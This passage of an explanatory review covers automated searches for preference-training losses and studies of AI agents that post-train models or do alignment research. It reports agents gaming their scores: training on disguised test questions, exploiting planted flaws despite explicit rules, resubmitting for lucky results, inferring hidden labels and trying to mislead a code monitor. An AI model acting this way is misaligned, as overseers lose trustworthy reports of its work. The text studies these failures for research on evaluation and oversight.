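If h(x) is x², the gap is the squared distance (x − y)². If h(x) is x log x, adding up the gaps over all possible answers gives the KL divergence. The choice of h determines which changes are penalized most. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same penalty as raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 under the squared distance, but about 39 times the penalty under the KL divergence (calculated from the formula). Repeating the DPO derivation with another mirror map replaces DPO's logarithm with h′.

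The search could therefore learn the outer function and the replacement for the logarithm. Each was a small neural network with 126 units whose output could only rise with its input. In the two-stage version, the robot first imitated the chosen examples and then trained with the loss, as in DPO. The one-stage version used no reference model, and its loss included an imitation term with a third learned curve.

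No language model proposed the candidates. The researchers used evolution strategies, a method that improves a set of numbers by testing random changes to them. Each step went as follows:

1. Draw 128 random changes to the curves and apply each one both forwards and backwards, which gives 256 slightly different losses.
2. Train a robot controller with each loss.
3. Run each controller 100 times in the simulator and average its true reward.
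4. Move the curves towards the changes that scored better forwards than backwards, in proportion to the difference.

A search of 256 steps trained 65,536 controllers (calculated from the published settings). Noise affects this procedure much less than it affects keeping the top scorer, because a controller that scores well by luck supplies only one of the 256 scores behind each step, and the next step trains new controllers.

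### What true reward could show

The robot was a simulated four-legged "ant" with a starting controller that already walked well. The new task was to walk without using the fourth leg. The starting controller scored 1,700 on this task, and a controller trained directly for it scored 3,900. The researchers recorded runs by both controllers and made 1,280 preference pairs from them, using the true reward to decide which run in each pair was better.

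They then made the data worse in two ways. For noisy data, they flipped 10% or 30% of the labels. For mixed-quality data, they picked the controller behind each run at random, so about half the pairs compared two runs by the same controller. Each entry below is the average reward of 25 separately trained controllers, with its standard error. The learned losses are one-stage losses with a learned outer function:

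| Method | Clean pairs | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,287 ± 62 | 2,344 ± 40 | 2,733 ± 45 | 2,049 ± 33 |
| DPO | 3,528 ± 58 | 2,766 ± 89 | 3,082 ± 80 | 1,519 ± 140 |
| IPO | 3,618 ± 44 | 2,937 ± 85 | 3,162 ± 66 | 1,133 ± 115 |
| CPO | 3,450 ± 55 | 2,322 ± 208 | 2,967 ± 58 | 2,000 ± 35 |
| SimPO | 3,683 ± 78 | 3,117 ± 185 | 2,314 ± 752 | −3,828 ± 341 |
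| Learned on mixed quality | 3,560 ± 333 | 3,627 ± 79 | 3,371 ± 410 | 2,681 ± 251 |
| Learned on 10% flipped | 3,861 ± 79 | 3,075 ± 87 | 3,724 ± 59 | 1,771 ± 107 |
| Learned on 30% flipped | 3,931 ± 69 | 3,244 ± 55 | 3,834 ± 82 | 3,417 ± 82 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the loss learned on such data beats the best existing method by 1,368 points, about 15 standard errors. A single training run would probably have been enough to detect this gap, because the standard errors imply that one controller's score varies by about 410 points. The existing methods also had an advantage, because their settings were tuned for each dataset while each learned loss kept the same settings throughout.

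The mirror maps contributed little. When the researchers fixed the outer function to the logistic one, the two-stage search rediscovered DPO and the one-stage search found variants of CPO. The larger gains came from learning the outer function, which is the part GPT-4 mostly varied in the MT-Bench search. The two-stage version with a learned outer function most closely matches that search. With 10% of labels flipped, it scored 3,490, compared with 3,082 for DPO, a difference of more than three standard errors, so a better outer function than DPO's does exist for this robot and this data.

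The learned losses also had a shape that people had avoided. Let d be the log probability of the chosen run minus that of the rejected one. DPO pushes less on a pair as the trained model orders it more confidently, but the learned losses push harder. The simplified formula for the loss learned on mixed-quality data gives a push of

1.7 + 0.66d + 1.08d²

in addition to the imitation term. This is 1.7 when the two runs are equally likely, 3.4 at d = 1 and 7.3 at d = 2.

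The loss learned with 30% of labels flipped relies on imitation alone when d is negative. This makes sense for noisy data, because a pair that the model orders "wrongly" may have the wrong label. PADLL, one of GPT-4's better losses, applies a milder version of the same idea by halving the weight of pairs with negative ρ.

### Why the learned losses failed on language models

Alfano and colleagues then tried the learned losses on language models. The rediscovered versions of CPO performed about as well as CPO itself. Losses with a learned outer function, which had done best on the robot, performed poorly, though the paper gives no figures for them.

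The researchers suggest two reasons. First, their robot data covered most of the situations the robot could meet, whereas preference pairs cover a tiny part of what a language model can write. A loss that keeps pushing the model on pairs it already orders correctly can therefore over-optimize on those few examples. Second, the search had shaped the curves only for log probabilities between −14 and −8, and they were irregular outside that range.

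The formula above shows how serious the second problem could be. On the robot, d could not exceed 6, and the push at 6 is about 45. The log probability of a long answer can be in the negative hundreds, so two answers can easily differ by 100. If the formula still held at d = 100, the push would be about 10,900, and a single pair could dominate a batch. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

The researchers designed TA-MPO by hand instead of repairing the learned losses. The first of its three schedules shifts from imitation to preference training at a constant rate, the second starts slowly and speeds up, and the third switches fairly abruptly about three-quarters of the way through training.

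On the robot, the second schedule scored highest and the third lowest in all four columns. The order was reversed on language models, where the third schedule had the highest AlpacaEval win rate and the second the lowest for every combination of model and data, with or without length control. A search that used the robot to pick a schedule would have picked the worst of the three for language models. With one training run per language model, the gaps between schedules are uncertain, but the robot scores clearly did not predict the order.

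The paper concludes that each lesson from the robot experiments carried over, but its results only partly support this. For example, adding an imitation term to SimPO raised the raw win rate from 27.5% to 35.1% on Capybara 7K but barely changed it on DPO Mix 7K.

Results can fail to carry over even between two simulated robots. The researchers tested five existing losses on the Hopper, a one-legged robot that had to learn from scratch. With 10% of labels flipped, IPO and DPO are the best two of the five on the ant and the worst two on the Hopper. The rank correlation between the losses' results on the two robots is −0.6 (calculated from the published averages). The published Hopper results include no learned losses.

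### An exact score can still reward luck

Xia and colleagues started their search from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each problem (eight in this study) and scores them. It subtracts the group's average from each score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and trains the model to make answers with positive results more likely. Gemini 3 Pro proposed changes, drawing on the code, scores and written diagnoses of earlier attempts. The researchers used each candidate to train a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 mathematics problems.

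Candidates were selected by their weighted average score on six mathematics tests. On three of them, the model had 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. The best of 63 variants, VM-AV-GRPO, raised the average from 47.8 to 52.5. On the 2025 AIME, a school competition with 30 problems, the model solved 13 when trained with VM-AV-GRPO and 8 with GRPO. Those five extra problems account for 3.3 points of the overall gain (calculated from the stated weights). On the three tests that allowed only one attempt, scores changed by +1.2, −0.4 and −0.1 points. VM-AV-GRPO may have made the model better at finding a correct answer within 32 attempts, but there is little sign that its first answer improved.

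The search used the same six tests to choose among the algorithms, so these results are not a held-out evaluation of the winner, although the paper calls them held-out and the model did not train on the test problems. The paper also reports only one training run per algorithm. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems on each of the two AIME exams in the score. Chance on those 20 problems alone would give the average a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 25 equally good algorithms would then score about 3 points too high, and the best of 63 about 3.5.

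In each round, Xia and colleagues' system kept three algorithms as starting points for new ones. When they compared pairs of these parents, they found that in 26 of 50 pairs the lower-scoring parent's best descendant was eventually better than the higher-scoring parent's. They take this as support for keeping weak but promising parents. But it is also another reason for caution, because 26 of 50 is about what one would expect if a parent's score contained no information about its descendants.

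An exact score doesn't prevent mistakes about why a candidate works, either. The paper credits much of the gain to "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by

√(average of the squared rewards − square of the average reward)

This formula is equivalent to the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. If two of eight answers are correct, both give 0.433. The parent algorithm had replaced GRPO's scaling with one computed over the whole batch, so the new formula mostly restored the original. AV-GRPO, the variant that introduced the formula, also had a stricter format penalty, less encouragement to explore and a lower limit on the divisor. Any real gain over GRPO must have come from changes like these. VM-AV-GRPO did add something new by computing the average and standard deviation only from answers in the correct format.

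### Better screening, and a narrower kind of transfer

In the search by Gu and colleagues, a neural network proposed many solutions to each problem, such as routes for a travelling salesman. The solution with the lower objective value in each pair was the chosen one, so the labels were exact. A language model wrote the candidate losses as code. Gu and colleagues first searched for the best loss with all pairs weighted equally, then kept that loss and searched for a better way to weight the pairs.

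Candidates had to pass several tests before any training. One checked that the loss favoured the better solution and reversed direction when the two solutions were swapped. A test like this would have caught GPT-4's faulty label-smoothing loss in the MT-Bench search without a training run. It would also have rejected DiscoPOP, which pushes the model towards the rejected answer when ρ is near zero. Screening saves computing time but builds in the researchers' assumptions about what a good loss looks like.

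The search tested each surviving candidate in two short training runs, one from scratch and one from a partly trained network, and scored it by its average improvement over an existing loss under the same conditions. This makes the search less likely to favour a loss that only helps early in training. The search that used MT-Bench trained every candidate briefly from the same model, so it lacked this protection.

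Gu and colleagues then froze the winning losses and trained new networks at full length, on problems of the original size and two other sizes. The first table column below is the size used in the search, and the figures are the percentage by which solutions cost more than those of a specialised solver. PO4COPs and BOPO are existing preference-based methods:

| Problem | Method | Search size | Smaller | Larger |
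|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | PO4COPs | 0.174 | 0.139 | 10.644 |
| | BOPO | 1.148 | 0.220 | 17.840 |
| | Discovered | 0.088 | 0.019 | 9.395 |
| Job-shop scheduling | PO4COPs | 36.841 | 30.140 | 7.996 |
| | BOPO | 8.108 | 4.077 | 7.700 |
| | Discovered | 7.629 | 3.048 | 7.641 |

The other sizes are a held-out test because the search didn't use them. The discovered losses also beat the preference-based baselines on delivery routes and on a second scheduling problem. Some leads are tiny, though, such as 0.06 points on the larger job-shop problems, and the main results have no error bars for repeated training. A lead that small might disappear with a different random seed.

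The losses were transferred only between sizes of the same problem. Results from existing methods show why transfer between different problems is harder. PO4COPs has a much smaller gap than BOPO on the travelling-salesman problem at the size used in the search, but a much larger one on job-shop scheduling. Gu and colleagues therefore argue for finding a separate loss for each task, which suggests that a loss found on routing problems or mathematics may be a poor choice for conversation.

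Their travelling-salesman loss also uses the difference in length between the two routes in a pair. As that difference grows, the loss applies a weaker push within the pair but gives the pair more weight in the batch. A preference pair for a chatbot usually records only which answer someone preferred. Ratings of each answer could replace route length, but if a language model supplies them, its biases would re-enter the training.

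### What a measured outcome leaves out

A preference-loss search for language models could train each model on ordinary preference pairs and then score it with verifiable rewards on mathematics or code. Length and formatting wouldn't raise the score unless they helped the model reach the right answer, and the judge's other preferences would no longer affect selection. But a program can't check whether a travel blog post about Hawaii is well written, so the score would also leave out everything else that makes a reply good, such as tact, clear explanation and a sense of what the user wants.

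Xia and colleagues acknowledge this limit for POISE, saying that its value for open-ended dialogue, code and tool use remains to be established.

The checker also has to measure what people intend. A verifiable reward removes the judge's opinion, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. In the scheduling task described earlier, a program earned a record score by leaving out 99 of 100 transactions.

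Several scores can cover more of the task than one. POISE tried this by asking for shorter answers without loss of accuracy. Of ten new variants, four produced answers both shorter and more accurate than GRPO's. The best one cut average length by 29% and scored 51.7, while another variant also meant to shorten answers made them 33% longer and scored only 27.8. The search could count length against a variant, whereas a judge may treat it as a sign of quality.

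*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) searched for trained models rather than losses, and it used three scores. A reward model scored helpfulness, a safety classifier scored harmlessness, and a set of factual questions tested honesty. The search favoured models that no other model beat on all three scores, and kept a varied collection of them. Helpfulness and harmlessness were negatively correlated (−0.67), so a single average would have hidden the conflict between them. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores still came from other models, so combining scores didn't remove the need for a judge.

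The same rule would have changed the outcome of the MT-Bench search. If the two scores are MT-Bench and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, four of the seven discovered losses remain. DiscoPOP is eliminated because PADLL and AQFL beat it on both scores. It remains if the second score is instead the win rate against the starting model. Using several noisy scores avoids an arbitrary average, but it can leave more candidates, some of which remain only by luck.

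Guo and colleagues also repeated every method 30 times, which gives a better estimate of MT-Bench's noise than the loss search could. The middle half of the ORPO models scored between 7.50 and 7.66. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.12, somewhat above the 0.08 estimated from the near-copies of DPO. With that much noise, more than half of all pairs of models trained with the same loss would differ by more than 0.09, which was DBAQL's winning lead.

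### People as the final test

The most direct test for open-ended conversation is to show people answers from two unnamed models and ask which they prefer. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Alfano and colleagues report such a test, and Guo and colleagues say it was beyond the scope of their study.

Human votes are noisy because raters disagree. Suppose that one answer to each prompt really is better, that every rater picks it with the same accuracy, and that their mistakes are independent. If two raters agree on a share A of prompts, a model's lead over 50% shrinks by a factor of √(2A − 1), and the number of votes needed grows by 1/(2A − 1). For a new loss whose model gives the better answer to 55% of prompts, the formula gives:

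| Agreement between raters | Win rate that voters produce | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0% | about 780 |
| 81% | 53.9% | about 1,270 |
| 70% | 53.2% | about 1,960 |
| 60% | 52.2% | about 3,920 |

The vote counts are those needed for an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level. Human raters in the MT-Bench study agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out, but the models they compared differed widely in quality. Agreement would probably be lower for two models that differ only in their loss. Collecting extra votes on new prompts is usually better than collecting more on the same ones, because each new prompt also reduces the noise from the choice of questions.

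If each comparison takes three minutes, 1,960 votes take 98 hours of work, or 9,800 hours for a hundred candidates. A language-model judge could make 1,960 comparisons for between $0.49 and $8.15 at the prices given earlier. For one or two finalists, though, 98 hours is a small burden compared with adopting a loss that doesn't help.

The votes also need to cover more than one trained model per loss. The two DPO models in the MT-Bench search differed by 3.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval against the starting model. If the true win rate between a DPO model and a new-loss model varies by that much between pairs of training runs, no number of votes on three pairs of models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true average win rate of 55%. With 20 pairs, about 970 votes would be enough if the raters agreed perfectly. The 40 training runs would take about 160 GPU-hours with the recipe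 from the loss search.

People, like a language-model judge, can reward style over accuracy. Including some questions with checkable answers in the final test, and reporting those results separately, can reduce this problem, so that a loss can't win on style while making the model less accurate.

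## What does this imply when AI systems design the training of other AI systems?

AI agents that train other models can raise a score in more ways than a program that only proposes losses. In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 received one fitness number for each loss, so any overfitting to the judge came from selection alone. Current agents can read the evaluation code, choose the training data, run experiments and study the trained model's mistakes. An agent can therefore find a flaw in the scorer and exploit it deliberately, and in some transcripts the agent names the flaw in its written reasoning.

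Agents have improved small models on many measured targets, and several of those improvements have held up on tests the agents never saw. In the same studies, some agents also gamed their scores. The idea that a judge's errors could pass from one generation of models to the next is still mostly conjecture.

### Agents that train a model for a benchmark

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do all of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. It had to find its own data and write the training code. Five of the benchmarks, on mathematics, science, coding and function calling, have answers that a program can check. GPT-5-mini judged the answers on the other two, creative writing and health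 advice, which together make up about 27% of the overall score (our calculation from the published weighting formula).

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for their developers' finished versions. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the untrained models reached 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples. Agents did best on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's finished version scored 67%. In creative writing, no agent got much above 10%, while the finished models scored 70.2%.

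Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% on the same test for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which changes one part of the training pipeline at a time to see which changes help. The best creative-writing score in its comparison is 36.7%. That score depends entirely on the judge, so it can't show how much of the rise comes from better writing and how much from a closer fit to the judge's preferences.

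The agents in *PostTrainBench* could choose any training method, but almost all of them used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers. Only one run used a preference loss, DPO. The agents put most of their effort into data and settings, and none of them searched for a new loss.

The agents could also test their models on the target benchmark as they worked. In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 scored successive versions of a model on 150 of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval. Even when an agent follows every rule, the score of the best version it keeps tends to overstate that version's ability, an effect known as the winner's curse.

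Some agents broke the rules. A language-model judge checked each run's code and data, and flagged runs received the untrained model's score. In the later and larger part of the evaluation, the judge flagged 23 cases of test material in the training data across five agents. Some agents trained on test questions directly, and a few disguised the questions as new examples. Others studied the grading criteria or the test questions the model had failed, then wrote training data to match. In a separate violation, one agent submitted a ready-made model instead of its own.

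Some violations were unintentional. One public dataset labelled its test questions as training data, which could mislead an agent that was trying to follow the rules. One agent acknowledged a ban on using a paid model service, then used the service hours later. Rank and colleagues think that the ban was no longer in its working memory by then.

They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, because Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But the link between ability and rule-breaking is uncertain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

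### How often agents take a shortcut

*PostTrainBench* shows that agents sometimes game a score, but not how often they do so when it is easy. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured this in *BAITBENCH*. They built three prediction tasks from artificial data, each with a deliberate flaw that made it easy to raise the public score. A method that relied on the flaw would do badly on a second test set, which was hidden from the agent. Two tasks also contained a real pattern to learn. In the third, the labels were random, so a method that didn't use the flaw could do no better than chance.

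Half of the runs included a rule in the prompt that warned against exploiting leaks and duplicated data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then decided whether the final solution relied on the flaw. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it did, averaged over the two judges:

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
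| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The overall rate was 57.1%. Kimi K2.5's rate is misleadingly low because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The figures with the rule are more worrying. Without it, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to raise the public score and didn't mention validity, so using the flaw could be a fair reading of the task. With it, they stated plainly what they didn't want, and agents still did it more than half the time. Six of the seven agents had named the shortcut or questioned their own method in most of the runs that both judges flagged. The researchers also asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it,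 which made no difference (56.3% with the request, 55.6% without).

Both judges were also agents under test, and another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from the same family as one of the judges. So GLM-5.2, whose family had no agent in the study, graded the runs again. It flagged 59.5% of them, close to the original figure.

The rate was also much higher on the two tasks with a real pattern to learn (82.5% and 72.5%) than on the one with random labels (16.3%). All three tasks used an exact score, so replacing a judge with a measured outcome does not by itself stop an agent from exploiting the scorer. But these were small data-analysis problems, and an agent that trains a language model may behave differently.

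### An exact score for a research problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. People may one day face a similar problem when they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. On the main dataset, each label marks the better of two chat answers, so the task resembles preference training with an unreliable rater.

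The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% with the weak model's labels, the score is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. We estimate that the agents' 800 total hours were about seven times the researchers', assuming eight-hour days. Part of the difference may come from this extra effort, as it may when a tuned method is compared with an untuned baseline.

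A remote server, rather than a judge, scored each method by comparing its predictions with hidden labels. The agents could submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively made the test set part of the development process. Some agents kept the luckiest of many random seeds or used repeated submissions to work out hidden labels. On mathematics and coding, agents also found ways to get the answers without learning from the weak model.

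The researchers had predicted none of this, and after they patched the old tricks, agents found new ones. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

The researchers tried two methods on other tasks, with mixed results. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were poor for code.

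The researchers applied one method at full scale, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, so its failure doesn't show that the 0.97 method would fail too. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's preferences worked badly, and they tried no other.

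### Agents that correct unwanted behaviour

The other two Anthropic studies are closer to ordinary alignment training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced a system that starts from one example of unwanted behaviour. An agent works out what kinds of prompts might provoke the same behaviour and generates many such prompts, along with similar-looking harmless ones. A second agent then repeatedly trains the model, adjusting the mix of data and the training settings after each attempt.

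Zhang and colleagues used the system mainly on Qwen 2.5 7B, to reduce sycophancy (flattering users' mistaken beliefs), political bias and vulnerability to a type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. To make judging easier, they stated in the judge's prompt whether the request was unsafe and what a good response would look like.

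A3's results on outside benchmarks are substantial, but less impressive than those on its own tests. The trained model failed 5.3% of the time on A3's hardest sycophancy prompts, which were kept out of training. On an existing sycophancy benchmark, its failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, but a reader who saw only the first result would think the problem was almost solved. The model's score on an outside test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and its general knowledge scores barely changed.

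The method worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, which lost other abilities more easily. To protect them, the agent devoted 85% of the training data to ordinary material, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by little more than two points.

### The study of ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, shared their results and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time.

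On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the trained model achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 50%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these gains over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. With an ordinary average, a method could win with a large gain on one benchmark and little or none on the rest.

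The researchers also took precautions against gaming. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure stayed hidden altogether. Before every run, the agent had to describe its method in writing, and a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor checked the code for banned data or help from a stronger model.

The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the best methods achieved from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

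Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose one leading method per failure for two more tests. The first test used models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The second used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the trained model over several turns, and a judge grades the conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every case. This is the strongest result in the main experiments because the researchers did not use Petri to choose the methods.

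When the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. A loss search that relies on MT-Bench alone could have the same problem.

The agents often used preference training. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used it, mostly with DPO. In follow-up tests, the choice of training objective mattered more than the data. But the objectives in this study ranged from imitation to preference training, so the finding doesn't show that one preference loss is better than another.

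#### What the improvements cost

The first version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability, and the revised version says they "largely" did. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows exact instructions, fell for all ten methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed the researchers' capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. By our calculation, if rises and falls were equally likely and the results independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. A search that rewards safety scores and checks everything else leniently can therefore select methods that do modest harm elsewhere.

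#### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the agents achieved 67% of the possible improvement and the best human idea achieved 10%. For sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%.

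The agents had a large advantage because they could see their scores and try again, and the human researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Still, the result suggests that agents can supply good ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

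#### Gaming under supervision

The researchers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". GPT-4 benefited from lucky scores in the DiscoPOP search without seeking them, but this agent knew the scores were noisy and tried to exploit that. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method.

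The rate of 2.4% is much lower than *BAITBENCH*'s 54.0% with a rule in the prompt, but the two rates measure different things. *BAITBENCH* made a shortcut available in every run. Chen and colleagues screened the code before each run, which probably discouraged or blocked some shortcuts. Their count also includes only cheating that a Claude-based review confirmed, and agents and reviewers built on the same model may overlook the same things.

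### Who graded the results?

The studies differ in how closely the grader is related to the agents and the models they trained:

| Experiment | Agents | Trained model | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PostTrainBench* | Claude, GPT, Gemini and others | Qwen, SmolLM and Gemma | Exact answers, or GPT-5-mini |
| Weak-to-strong study | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3 4B | Hidden labels |
| A3, own tests | Not named | Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
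| Ten failures, benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Small open models | Fixed rules or language-model judges |
| Ten failures, Petri | Claude Opus 4.8 | Small open models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The weak-to-strong study has the most independent grader, and its best method still did well on mathematics and coding. In the study of ten failures, the Petri judge came from the same model family as the agents, but not the same family as the trained models. The judge could therefore favour behaviour that Claude agents tend to train into a model. The monitor stopped the agents from using Claude's own answers as training data, which would have been the most direct way for this bias to affect the results. Agreement between Petri and the fixed-rule benchmarks also gives some protection, because fixed rules do not have this bias.

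Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a family of AI models training and checking itself. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, using about 2,400 examples. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

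The agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. If the audit used the same judge as the main experiments, the designer, the trained model and the judge were all Claude models. The result shows that an agent can raise this score with few resources. Confirming that the two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 behave about equally well would require an unrelated judge or human raters.

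### How a judge's errors could reach later models

The long-term worry is that a judge's mistakes could become part of the systems that later design and grade other models. The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them varies:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A judge makes systematic errors | Tests of length, style and preference for related models | Well supported |
| Selection favours training methods that fit those errors | Follows if methods differ in how much they benefit, but the DiscoPOP results give only weak signs of it | Likely, size unknown |
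| Developers use the selected method on many models | Hugging Face's training tool includes DiscoPOP | Possible, no harm shown |
| Some of those models become judges or researchers | Anthropic's studies use Claude models in both roles | Models already fill these roles, but not ones shown to carry such an error |
| The error survives and grows over generations | No direct test in the studies above | Conjecture |

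A loss can pass on few of a judge's errors, because it can only strengthen or weaken what is already in the preference data. An agent that writes thousands of training examples can pass on far more, including specific opinions and habits. Inherited errors are therefore a greater concern when an agent controls the data than in a search like the one that found DiscoPOP.

Whether errors would grow depends on how much of each one survives a generation. As a simple model, suppose that each new generation inherits a share r of the previous error and adds a new error of size b:

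next error = r · (current error) + b

The error levels off at 2b if r is 0.5 and at 10b if r is 0.9, and it grows without limit if r is 1 or more. Fresh human labels, unrelated judges and measured outcomes all lower r. A closed loop in which one family of models writes the data, grades the answers and trains the next judge would tend to raise it.

None of these studies measured r. The nearest evidence is the leakage experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a judge still favoured models that had learned from its answers indirectly. The experiment did not test whether those models would repeat the judge's errors if used as judges. Researchers could test this by giving a judge a known bias, using it to train several generations of judges, and comparing each generation's judgments with human labels.

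### When nobody can easily check the work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader version of this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a conceptual rather than experimental paper. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe, and argue that it could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

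The central concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is judging how well a good benchmark score predicts a model's behaviour in the real world. If people approve or reject an agent's work on such tasks, training favours work that looks right to them, and the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones they can't see. A loss search has the same problem, because selection removes only the flaws that the judge penalises.

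They also worry about combining evidence from audits that share blind spots. Suppose each of three audits has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on judges with the same blind spot, all three could miss it as often as one time in ten. Agents built on the same model may share assumptions as well as blind spots, and they can produce so much research that people have trouble spotting the connections.

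Chen and colleagues respond that their problem is safer to automate because a method's success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance. They called these benchmarks objective in the first version of their paper but sensibly dropped the word in the revision, since language models grade some of them. People still had to choose the benchmarks and decide what an improvement on them means, which is the kind of judgement that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and that agents can't fix a failure nobody has a test for.

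Anthropic expects evaluation to replace ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of research. It also warns in its summary that agents' methods may become too strange for people to verify. Wen and colleagues report that, for now, they can understand the methods and check them in much less time than it takes to invent them.

### The case for letting agents do the research

Several results support the more optimistic view that agents make real improvements. The top methods in the study of ten failures passed every hidden benchmark, which they should have failed if they had only fitted their scorers. Most also did well in audits that played no part in choosing them. A3 improved scores on benchmarks that other researchers had designed. These results come mostly from small models and known problems, and the tests came soon after training.

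Human-led research has many of the same weaknesses. People chose DiscoPOP after looking at the tests meant to check it, companies have submitted dozens of private versions to a public leaderboard, and researchers often tune a new method more carefully than the baselines. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains undetected errors, which later work can correct in most fields. They fear that in alignment a flawed model could be in use before anyone notices the flaw, and that agents' errors will be harder to spot than people's.

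Automation can also make selection easier to see. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before they saw its score, and the system recorded failed attempts along with successful ones. Human researchers usually publish the method that worked and leave out most of those that failed. With a complete record, a reader can count the attempts behind a winning score and judge how much of that score might be luck.
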